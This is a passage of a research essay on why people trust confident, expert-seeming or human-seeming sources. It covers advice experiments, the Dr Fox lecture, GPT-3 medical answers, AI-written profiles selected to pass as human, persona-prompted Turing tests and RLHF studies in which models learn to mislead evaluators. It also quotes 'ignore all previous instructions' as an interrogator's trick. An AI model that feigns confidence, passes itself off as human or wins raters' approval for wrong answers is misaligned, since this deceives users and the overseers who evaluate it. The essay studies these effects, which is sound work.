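Most clients check some claims and not others. If this client checks one of the overconfident adviser's claims at random, she has a 70% chance of finding nothing wrong. With two checks the chance is 7/10 × 6/9 ≈ 47%, and with three it is about 29%. The participants who had to pay for feedback checked a confident adviser about one time in eight and a hesitant one about one time in three. At the first rate, the client would check about one claim in ten, probably find it true, and perhaps trust the adviser more as a result.

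Even reliable checking may not make advisers admit what they don't know. Backus and Little (2018) model experts who care about looking competent. Incompetent experts are more likely to lack an answer, so saying "I don't know" damages an expert's reputation. In their model, the prospect of being fact-checked is never enough on its own to make uninformed experts say it. This is compatible with the finding that hesitant advisers lose less credibility when they are wrong, because those advisers always gave an answer.

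### Mercier's defence of human vigilance

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who worked on both the theory of epistemic vigilance and the commitment experiments, thinks people are much harder to mislead than all this might suggest. *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (Mercier, 2021) argues that people reject messages that clash with their beliefs unless the source has earned their trust or gives good arguments. He thinks this is why propaganda, political campaigns and advertising nearly always fail to persuade large groups. Some false beliefs do become popular, but he argues that people mostly hold them "reflectively", so these beliefs have little effect on behavior, and that many bring social benefits.

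The experiments support part of this. Participants trusted an adviser less after seeing his errors, especially if he had been confident. A deceiver will gain little by sounding confident if he deals with the same people repeatedly on matters where they learn the truth.

A new source has no record of errors, so on Mercier's account the listener's protection comes mainly from her own beliefs. These help if she has firm beliefs about the matter, but she may have none that the claim would contradict. Participants in the weight-guessing study had their own estimates, yet with no feedback they moved nearly all the way to a stranger's figure when the stranger sounded sure. It was sensible to defer, since they knew the stranger had seen a better picture, but they deferred as much to advisers who were always wrong as to advisers who were always right.

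Participants found a confident, accurate adviser less credible when they could not see that he was accurate, but they followed him just as closely. They rated his credibility 3.54 when they could not see his accuracy and 4.41 when they could. These ratings support a reply Mercier could make, that people do not fully trust a confident stranger. However, participants moved 89% of the way towards his advice in the first case and 84% in the second, a difference too small to mean anything.

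Long acquaintance with an adviser gives no protection if his mistakes never come to light. His record then looks the same as that of an adviser who makes none, so he can earn trust in the way Mercier describes. Michaelian adds that people sometimes avoid finding out that someone has lied to them. The listener can still ask for reasons, the other route to belief that Mercier allows, but this helps only if she understands the subject well enough to judge them. Mercier also can't dismiss all the listener's mistaken beliefs as ones that people don't act on, since someone who asks an adviser which stock to buy usually intends to buy one.

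So his defence is strongest where a speaker tries to change people's minds about something they already have views on, and weakest where people ask questions that they cannot answer or check themselves. It also matters whether the speaker shares the listeners' interests. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* concludes that trusting confident people may be justified in cooperative settings, such as a committee choosing the best applicant, but leaves listeners open to people who fake confidence, such as influencers with something to sell. On complicated subjects like climate change, experts may also be more reluctant to sound certain than people with only a superficial understanding, so relying on confidence could be worse than ignoring it.

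### Language models that sound sure

People often ask chatbots questions like this, where they have no firm view and no easy way to check the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with how reliable the answers were. When the model explained its answers in its usual style, people overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve the answers. The researchers then changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. People's confidence came closer to the model's, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

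Length is another generic sign of trustworthiness. A person needs some knowledge, or at least some effort, to give a long and detailed explanation, but a language model can produce one as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers if the model gave sources or if its explanation contradicted itself. People can check an explanation's content for contradictions without feedback or a record of past answers, so this check works on a new source too. But it will miss wrong answers from a model that has learned to explain them consistently.

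The inequality for faked confidence applies to a language model if *g* stands for whatever its training rewards. If the people who rate a model's answers during training prefer assertive ones and miss some errors, training can reward the model for sounding sure when it is wrong. The model then uses the same manner with every user, including those whose judgments played no part in training.

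## An actor who lectured as an expert, and medical answers written by machines

Looking competent can help a deceiver more than sounding certain, especially because people tend to consult experts about things they don't understand, and so have trouble noticing when an expert is talking nonsense. Researchers have studied how persuasive the appearance of expertise can be, first with an actor who knew nothing about his subject and more recently with a language model answering medical questions.

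### The Dr Fox lecture

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published an account of a lecture they had staged. According to Knight (1977), in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, they chose a professional actor who looked distinguished and sounded authoritative, and presented him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He lectured on the use of game theory, the mathematics of strategic decisions, in medical education. The researchers had written the lecture to be nonsense, full of contradictions, bad logic and references to unrelated subjects. *Effects of Teaching Style, Lecture Content and Student Academic Major* (Spence, 1976) reports that they told him to answer questions with double talk, invented words and contradictory statements.

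The actor gave the lecture three times, to 11 people at a teacher-training conference, 11 mental health educators, and 33 educators and administrators taking a graduate course in the philosophy of education. These group sizes come from a commenter who had read the original paper, in the LessWrong discussion *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*. Each group gave more favourable answers than unfavourable ones on a short questionnaire, and Knight says that nobody realised the lecture was a hoax. Over 90% said it had stimulated their thinking, according to David Walker. Some said they had read Dr Fox's publications.

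The actor had to know how an expert sounds to an educated audience, but he did not have to know anything about the people in the room. The same script worked on all three groups. Even their questions did not expose him, because listeners can catch an impostor that way only if they know enough to recognise a bad answer. These audiences knew about education but probably very little about game theory, so he could answer almost any question with double talk.

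The study is weaker than its fame suggests. Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lecture*, notes that it had no control group, so we can't tell how these audiences would have rated a sensible lecture by the same man, or the same nonsense from a dull speaker. The questions were also undemanding. Listeners had to say whether Dr Fox seemed interested in his subject, used enough examples and presented his material in an interesting way, but not whether they had understood the lecture. The commenter in *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* objects that a listener could truthfully say yes to most of these questions about a nonsensical lecture.

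### Separating style from content

Ware and a colleague, Reed Williams, soon took up some of these problems in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (1974). The same actor recorded six versions of a lecture on the biochemistry of memory, this time with nobody introducing him. The scripts made 26, 14 or 4 teaching points, with filler replacing whatever the researchers had cut, and he delivered each one either with enthusiasm, humour and charm or without them. Each of 207 students watched one version, rated it and took a 26-question multiple-choice test.

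| Delivery | Teaching points | Average test score | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 26 | 12.5 | 58.0 |
| Lively | 14 | 10.9 | 59.1 |
| Lively | 4 | 9.5 | 53.9 |
| Flat | 26 | 9.5 | 48.7 |
| Flat | 14 | 7.7 | 35.5 |
| Flat | 4 | 8.4 | 34.4 |

The students rated the fullest lecture best when the delivery was flat, but their ratings hardly depended on the content when it was lively, although those who saw the fuller lectures did better on the test. They rated the lively lecture that covered 4 points slightly above the flat one that covered 26, though the difference may be due to chance.

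The test scores make that last comparison less damning. Students who watched the lively lecture with almost no content scored 9.5 on average, the same as those who watched the flat lecture full of content. If they learned as much from both, they had no reason to rate them differently, and liveliness would be a fair sign of a useful lecture. But Ware and Williams warn that a lively lecturer may have made students try harder on the test.

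Later experiments gave mixed results on whether a lively delivery helps people learn. Spence reports that when Williams and Ware repeated the work in 1976, also varying the students' incentive to learn, a lively delivery no longer raised test scores. In his own experiment with 62 students, the better delivery did raise them. Across the experiments, however, students' ratings of a lively lecturer barely depended on how much he taught. In 1977 Williams and Ware showed students a second lecture with the same style and content as the first, and their ratings still did not reflect what the lectures contained.

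### What the audience believed

An audience can enjoy a lecture without believing it. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several groups of students and tried to eliminate the high ratings. According to Kurtz, they dropped the introduction that presented Dr Fox as a world expert, reworded the questions so that agreeing meant criticising him, and warned students that people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire states. They also showed the film to graduate students who had studied game theory. The students still rated him favourably, but when asked whether they had learned anything, almost all of them said no.

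This result supports Mercier's view that people are hard to fool. It also matches an older anecdote that Ware and Williams repeat about a lecturer who spoke confidently in vague generalities on a topic he did not know. The students applauded, and many wanted to invite him back, but they later admitted they could not remember anything informative he had said.

A listener may say she learned nothing from Dr Fox's lecture because she noticed that it made no sense, or because she thinks it made sense to people cleverer than she is. In the second case she still takes him for an expert, and might follow his advice on a subject where she had to act. Peer and Babad's question about learning does not distinguish between these two listeners. Sperber and colleagues describe something similar among the followers of gurus and celebrated thinkers. If a follower judged an obscure pronouncement by his own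 beliefs, he would reject it, and would then have to doubt the authority too. So he assumes that it has a proper meaning that he has only half understood.

### Medical answers from GPT-3

People who ask medical questions often do have to act on the answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, where registered doctors answer questions from the public, and had GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, answer them too. Four physicians then judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

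Three experiments each had about 100 online participants. Every participant read ten questions, each with one answer drawn at random from a pool of 30 answers by doctors, 30 high-accuracy answers by GPT-3 and 30 low-accuracy answers by GPT-3. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer. They were right about half the time, which is what chance would give, and they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

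In the second experiment, participants did not know where the answers came from. They said whether each answer was valid and gave it other ratings from 1 to 5.

| | High-accuracy GPT-3 | Low-accuracy GPT-3 | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

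Participants trusted GPT-3's better answers more than the doctors' answers. They trusted its worse answers about as much as the doctors', and the small differences in GPT-3's favour could be due to chance. GPT-3's answers were no longer than the doctors', so length cannot explain these results, although longer answers raised people's confidence in the 2025 experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Participants found GPT-3's answers easier to understand. Some of the doctors' answers read like hasty notes, and one, on how to tape fingers for American football, was full of spelling mistakes.

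GPT-3's answers could also seem trustworthy when they sounded uncertain. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader who knows nothing about lungs could mistake GPT-3's uncertainty for a good doctor's caution.

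The percentages in the table show how little the participants' own judgment helped them. They accepted 87% of the low-accuracy answers. This is a false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator accepts as correct, if we count low-accuracy answers as wrong. Suppose a reader with the same habits went through all 150 of GPT-3's answers and kept those she judged valid. The share of high-accuracy answers among them would be

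(0.56 × 0.95) / (0.56 × 0.95 + 0.44 × 0.87) ≈ 58%,

compared with 56% if she had kept everything.

Some of the "low accuracy" answers may have been acceptable, however, because an answer fell into that category if one physician said "yes" and the other three said "maybe". The physicians may also have been harsh. Six others, who rated GPT-3's answers and the doctors' answers without knowing who had written which, found them about equally accurate. Physicians who knew the source rated GPT-3's answers lower, and that group included three of the four who had done the original sorting. The participants may therefore have been less mistaken than the study's title suggests.

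The participants were also not the patients. GPT-3 was answering a stranger's question and had no information about the person who would read its answer in the experiment, which makes the study a good example of trust won without a model of the individual. But the participants lacked a patient's best check on an answer, which is private knowledge of the case. The mother of a coughing baby knows things about the baby that a participant playing her part does not, and she has more reason to be careful.

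Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to hold for newer models, since those can also produce made-up information. But the models people consult now are far more accurate than GPT-3, which changes the risk. If a model gave good answers 95% of the time and readers judged them as these participants did, about 95.4% of the answers they accepted would be good. Readers would be much safer, but almost entirely because of the model, since they would still reject only about one bad answer in eight.

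### Certificates and who checks them

Societies certify experts and punish people who claim a certificate falsely, as Sperber and colleagues point out. The public therefore doesn't have to judge experts by their manner. Examiners know more than the candidate, so they can test what an audience cannot. Peer review is a similar check on individual scientific claims, in which other specialists assess a paper before a journal publishes it.

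A medical licence comes close to meeting Bacharach and Gambetta's condition for a trustworthy sign. A fraud may be able to seem warm and learned as easily as a doctor can, but it is very hard to pass medical examinations without knowing medicine. An actor could forge a licence, but he would risk prosecution.

However, claiming a qualification is much easier than earning one, so the system protects people only if somebody checks the claim. Dr Fox's audiences heard that he was an authority from the people who had invited them to listen, and took their word for it. Not everyone has to check. If each of his 55 listeners had independently had a 5% chance of looking him up, the chance that at least one of them would do so is

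1 − 0.95⁵⁵ ≈ 94%.

One sceptic could have warned the rest. Such warnings work well against an impostor who appears before many people under one name, so a false doctor who stays in a small town is more likely to be caught than one who keeps moving.

The institutional check works less well for a chatbot's answers. Each user gets a separate answer in private, so when one user finds a mistake, others learn little about their own answers. A chatbot also has no licence to lose. People who ask a chatbot a medical question have usually skipped the institutional check, perhaps because seeing a doctor takes time and money. People skip even cheap checks, as participants in the weight-guessing study usually did when they had to pay for feedback.

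In their third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told each participant that all the answers they would read came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI, choosing the label at random. Participants could not verify the label, and it made little difference to most ratings. They trusted GPT-3's high-accuracy answers more when falsely told that a doctor had written them, but the same label did not noticeably raise their trust in its low-accuracy answers. Participants seem to have relied mainly on how the answers read.

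The institutions also have weaknesses. Sperber and colleagues allow that certification can be inadequate or corrupt, and that a whole field may be full of errors. Peer reviewers are supposed to judge only a paper's content, but the author's reputation often sways them, which is why some journals hide the author's name. Physicians who knew that answers came from GPT-3 rated them lower than a different group of physicians who did not know. Knowing the source may have swayed them in the same way, or the two groups may have had different standards.

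When people cannot rely on an institution, they can judge a source by its results. Sperber and colleagues defend the use of search engines in this way, since people who don't know how Google ranks pages can still see that it usually finds what they want. Results are a poorer guide to medical advice. Most coughs clear up whatever the patient does, so bad advice about a cough will usually seem to have worked.

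## Online profiles selected to look human

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) came close to directly testing the claim that a process which keeps whatever people accept will find the signs they trust on its own. However, its participants judged whether a text looked human, not whether they believed it. GPT-3's medical answers and Dr Fox's lecture don't test the claim, because nobody selected the answers for looking trustworthy or tried out drafts of the lecture on successive audiences.

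### Telling people from machines

The researchers collected real profiles from three websites where people decide whether to trust strangers: Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid, and the freelancing site Guru.com. They fine-tuned language models on these profiles, using GPT-2 for the Airbnb hosts and a small version of GPT-3 for the other two groups, and had the models write new ones. Across six experiments, 4,600 participants, who knew that an AI system had written some of the profiles, rated a total of 7,600 profiles on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written".

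In the three main experiments, half of the profiles came from a machine, so guessing would be right half the time. Participants were right 52.2% of the time about hosts, 51.4% about daters and 50.3% about freelancers. Bonuses and feedback made no real difference. The researchers offered some of those who judged dating profiles a bonus worth more than twice their basic pay for getting 9 out of 12 right, and accuracy was 51.6%. After every profile, they told some of those who judged freelancers whether they had been right, and accuracy was 51.2%.

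These participants were wary because their task was to spot machine-written profiles. But they spent a median of only 14 seconds on each profile, and 12 profiles is not many to learn from, even with feedback. More practised readers might do better.

Participants were barely more accurate than chance, but they tended to make the same mistakes. Jakesch and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often judges agree with how often they would agree by luck. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than luck, and 1 means complete agreement. Here it was 0.07, which is small but far too large to be due to luck in a sample of this size.

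### The mistakes people share

To find out what participants were responding to, the researchers measured features of each profile and used them to predict whether participants judged the profile to be AI-generated and whether it really was. The table gives some of the results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that profiles with more of the feature were more likely to be judged AI-generated (or to be AI-generated), and a ratio below 1 means they were less likely.

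| Feature of the profile | Judged AI-generated | Actually AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| Greater length | 0.90 | 1.08 |

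Participants were right to suspect nonsense and repetition. But they also took bad grammar, unusual word pairs and long words as signs of a machine, when people were more likely to produce them. They took contractions as a sign of a person, though the models used them more. Frequent use of "I", mentions of family and greater length also made a profile seem more human, but the models wrote that way about as often as people did.

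The profiles contained useful cues. The researchers asked 1,300 other people whether each profile was nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without asking who had written it. A simple rule that called a profile AI-generated if at least a third of its readers found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time. Participants who judged directly whether a profile was AI-generated were right 51.7% of the time, apparently because they mixed these cues with misleading ones.

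Participants also disagreed systematically about what errors meant. About 7% of their explanations treated errors as a sign of a clumsy machine, and about 5% treated them as a sign of a fallible human. No amount of bad grammar would satisfy both groups, so a generic imitation can't convince everyone on this point.

### Selecting profiles by pooled judgments

The researchers used more than 50,000 judgments from the main experiments to train two classifiers to predict whether participants would take a profile for human. One was a regression on 15 features like those in the table. The other was a small version of GPT-2 trained on the text itself, with no features chosen in advance. On profiles not used in training, the classifiers predicted participants' judgments correctly 57.6% and 58.1% of the time, respectively. Both used only the text of a profile, with no information about the person judging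 it.

The researchers then had the language models write many new profiles, ranked them with the classifiers and drew 100 at random from the top fifth in each of the three settings. About 200 new participants per setting judged a mix of these selected profiles, unselected machine profiles and real ones.

| Profiles | Judged human |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 51.7% |
| AI-generated, unselected | 51.6% |
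| AI-generated, selected | 65.7% |

The same language models wrote the selected and the unselected profiles, so the 14-point gain came from selection alone. The gain was largest for freelancers, where participants judged 71% of the selected profiles to be human.

One of the selected freelancer profiles has seven sentences, all beginning with "I". Its invented writer is a mother of three and grandmother of two in Iowa who loves to tell stories and is "very well at reading people". An unselected profile from the same model describes an engineer, also invented, with two degrees, a Texas licence and 30 years in electronics. The grandmother's profile has the family words and first-person pronouns that participants associated with people, and a classifier could pick it out without understanding why grandmothers seem human.

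Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023) quotes Hancock's worry that machines can now seem "more human than human". The comparison slightly favors the machines, because the researchers chose the machine profiles for looking human and the real ones at random. If they had ranked the real profiles with the same classifiers, the top fifth would probably have been judged human more often than average too. But a deceiver can generate thousands of profiles and post the best, while an honest freelancer usually writes one.

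### Why slight agreement is enough

A classifier that is right 58% of the time, trained on judges who barely agree, can still shift people's judgments substantially, because even a small kappa (the measure of agreement between judges) implies fairly large differences between profiles.

Suppose each profile has its own chance of seeming human to a randomly chosen participant. If that chance were 50% for every profile, two participants would agree only by luck. The more the chances vary, the more often participants agree, because some profiles look human to most people and others to few. For a yes-or-no judgment, kappa equals the variance of these chances divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average chance. With a kappa of 0.07 and an average of 50%,

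variance = 0.07 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0175

standard deviation = √0.0175 ≈ 0.13.

Two participants judging the same profile would then agree 53.5% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. But if the profiles' probabilities of seeming human follow a bell curve, about a third of them are below 37% or above 63%. An optimizer only has to find profiles at the upper end.

How far it gets depends on how many profiles it can choose from and how well it can predict which ones will seem human. Assume that it picks the best of 20, and that its predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with the true chances. Both numbers are assumptions for the sake of illustration. The best of 20 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen profile's chance of seeming human is about

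0.5 + 1.87 × 0.7 × 0.13 ≈ 67%.

The experiments allow a rough check on the 0.7 correlation. Participants disagree so much that even a classifier that knew each profile's exact chance of being judged human would predict single judgments correctly only about 60.5% of the time. The real classifiers reached about 58%, so they captured most of what could be learned, and their accuracy implies a correlation of roughly 0.7. Jakesch and colleagues selected profiles from the top fifth, which average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, a less strict selection than picking the best of 20. Starting from the 51.6% for unselected profiles, the same formula predicts about 64.5%, close to the 65.7% they observed.

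The gain from selection grows with the square root of kappa, so it shrinks more slowly than agreement does. If kappa were 0.01, picking the best of 20 profiles would still raise the chance from 50% to about 56%. If kappa were zero, selection would not help, because no profile would seem more human than any other to people in general.

Choosing from a larger pool helps, but the gains shrink as the pool grows. With the same assumptions, the best of 100 profiles would seem human about 73% of the time and the best of 1,000 about 80%. These figures are probably too high, since the classifiers were trained on ordinary profiles and may be inaccurate on extreme ones.

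A kappa of 0.07 also means that 93% of the variation in judgments is unrelated to which profiles seem human to people in general. Some of this variation is noise, and some may come from stable differences between people, such as how they judge bad grammar. The experiments show how much a deceiver can gain without individual models in a task where people's checks have very little in common. They do not show that such models are useless, because a deceiver with a model of each reader could use the stable differences.

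### Questioning the machine

People reading a profile can't ask it questions, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 are old models. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tested newer models and let judges question them. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a way to decide whether a machine can match human intelligence. A human judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, both claiming to be human, and then has to say which is the person. The machine passes if judges can't reliably pick the person.

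Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at their university and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After exclusions they analysed 1,023 five-minute games. They gave some of the language models a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with facts about the game and recent news. They also told others to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison they included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

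| Machine | Interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person almost three times out of four. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen later ran another 396 games with 15-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators picked it 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

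Most interrogators relied on generic cues. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They mostly explained their verdicts by citing the witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation. Some said that a typo or a gap in knowledge had made a witness seem human. Participants in the profile experiments, run before ChatGPT's release, had generally treated bad grammar as slightly suspicious. If people now expect machines to write flawlessly, a classifier trained on the earlier judgments might choose the wrong profiles today, but anyone who collected new judgments could train a new one.

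Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried stock tricks for breaking language models, such as telling them to ignore all previous instructions. Few tried this, and Jones and Bergen cannot tell whether the tricks worked or whether skilled interrogators were more likely to use them. Being able to ask questions seems to matter. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), which reviews several versions of the test, notes that judges who could not ask their own questions did worse than chance.

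Conversations are a harder test of the claim that a deceiver needs no model of the individual. GPT-4.5 wrote each reply with the whole conversation so far as input, so it could have inferred what an interrogator knew or suspected and adjusted its answers, but nobody examined its internals to check.

Comparing the prompts gets around part of this difficulty. GPT-4.5 could read the interrogator's messages with or without a persona, so its access to the individual was the same in both conditions. The persona doubled its success, yet Jones and Bergen had written it before any of these conversations and used it with every interrogator. They chose it because it had done best with these models in an earlier trial of five prompts and seven models. The change from losing to winning therefore came mostly from a fixed manner that suited people in general.

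The experiment cannot rule out that the persona helped only by giving the model a better way to use what it learned about each interrogator. But a program can reply to what a person says without modeling what the person believes. ELIZA's replies depend on what the other person types, and it has no representation of anyone.

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen similarly suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how. In this experiment, people wrote the persona and so supplied the knowledge of what interrogators expect. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, and add that real people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

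They resist the conclusion that the models won by simple tricks, arguing that a machine has to seem more human than the real person beside it, which takes more than slang. That is fair about the conversation, since a model that wrote nonsense in slang would have lost. But the models could still have passed a check that most people share.

The prompts told the models playing against students about current psychology courses, and those playing against Prolific workers about the pay. Students were still harder to fool, choosing LLaMa with the persona as the human 45% of the time, compared with 65% on Prolific. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could test for common ground, such as the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus.

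Judges elsewhere have been just as easy to fool, at least in writing. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a Turing test in Finland. Speech may be harder to fake, since none of the speech-to-speech systems tested in *Human or Machine?* (2026) passed as human, while listeners recognised real English conversations as human up to 87% of the time.

### Imitating someone the judge knows

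Common ground is a much stronger defence when the judge knows the person the machine is imitating. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ten years of private messages from one volunteer, more than 72,000 in all, to build five imitations of that person with a small language model. Judges saw the volunteer's real answer to a question mixed in with the imitations' answers, and ranked them by how likely the volunteer was to have written them.

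Five strangers, who knew only basic facts such as the volunteer's education and work, preferred some of the imitations to the real answers. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years picked the real answers most often. The study involved one volunteer and very few judges, but the pattern is what one would expect if strangers all rely on the same check, whether an answer sounds like something such a person might write, while friends can compare it with years of conversations.

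Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested a similar imitation in live conversation. They built a system from ten years of messages by one of the researchers, and had that person's friends and colleagues chat with two hidden partners for up to ten minutes. Judges picked the system over the real person in seven of 20 rounds, and over a friend imitating the researcher in seven of ten. With so few rounds, chance could explain both results.

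The rules of the game may matter more than the scores. To keep the game from becoming too easy, the researchers gave players a topic to discuss, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper. In the earlier games among friends, they also disqualified anyone who asked unrelated personal questions, like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" Private checks like this would have ended the game quickly.

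Both systems had a detailed model of the person they were imitating, but no specific information about the judges beyond what the messages contained. A deceiver may need to know a great deal about someone's friend, and perhaps about their shared history, to pass as that friend, but it needs neither to pass as a stranger from Iowa.

### Seeming human and being believed

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants whether they trusted the people in the profiles. A company looking for an engineer might believe that the grandmother in Iowa is a real person and still hire someone with engineering experience. Selecting profiles that seem human may even reduce clients' trust in them, since the classifiers favoured short words and family stories over the technical experience that clients want to read about.

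Seeming human matters most when people would trust a source less if they knew it was a machine. Jakesch and colleagues cite earlier findings that people have less trust in someone they suspect of using AI to write about themselves, and that people disclose more to a source they think is human and follow its advice more readily. A romance fraud or a plea for money would fail if the target knew a program wrote it. Medical advice seems different, since falsely labelling an answer as a doctor's or an AI's made little difference to participants in Shekar and colleagues' study.

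These experiments still deceived participants, who came to believe falsely that a person had written the text. But nothing they already knew could have warned them. A reader has no beliefs about a stranger in Iowa for a false profile to contradict, so she can judge it only by whether it makes sense and how it sounds. The selected profiles passed her check on the source, but she had almost nothing to check the message against. She would have much more if the same source tried to change her mind about immigration or taxes.

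## Language models trained on human approval

Researchers trained a simulated robot to grasp objects by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

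The training used no information about the evaluators except which clips they chose. That was enough because they all checked the robot by looking at the scene through the same camera, so a hand in the right place on the screen would satisfy any of them.

Developers now train chatbots with the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who rate a chatbot's answers have more evidence available than someone reading a stranger's online profile, because they can often compare an answer with a source, test it or look it up if they take the time.

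### How ratings become a training signal

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues separated learning the goal from learning how to achieve it, so people had to give feedback on only about 0.1% of what the system did. One simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices between clips. A person made these choices in less than an hour, while the figure practised for the equivalent of 70 hours.

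For a language model, the procedure usually has three steps:

1. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices.
3. The language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

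In the second step, developers commonly assume that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, *a* and *b*:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%.

Nobody needs to read the answers in the third step of RLHF, because a reward model scores them. Jakesch and colleagues' classifiers also stood in for human judges, but they only picked among finished profiles. RLHF changes the language model itself, so that it normally writes the kind of text that scores highly.

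The score only predicts whether people will approve of an answer, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers. Suppose raters approve 65% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises approval by 20 percentage points. If a more persuasive argument raised approval of the wrong answer to 70%, the gain would be 25 points. Training can reward both changes, and which one the model learns depends partly on which is easier. When the model cannot work out the right answer, it can gain approval only by becoming more persuasive. If raters reliably spotted wrong answers, making those answers more persuasive would not raise their approval.

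### Paid evaluators against two small models

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's unit tests, which run a program on a given input and check the output. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

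The researchers used Meta's Llama-2-7B for the reading questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for the programs. Both are small language models, with about 7 billion parameters each. The researchers first fine-tuned the models to imitate good examples, then trained them further on one of three reward signals.

The task-specific signal for the reading questions came from a reward model trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments of this sort. The general signal came from a reward model trained on choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two language models and say which answer is better. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, students checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

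The evaluators had reason to be careful. Freelancers judging the reading questions earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one, while students judging the programs could earn $9 for being certain and right but only $1 for being certain and wrong. The researchers had also screened both groups. They hired 45 freelancers and kept 35 after a trial, dropping those who did very badly, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued. They chose the ten programming evaluators in a similar way from 20 students, all with Python experience. The freelancers could see the passage and had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

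| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

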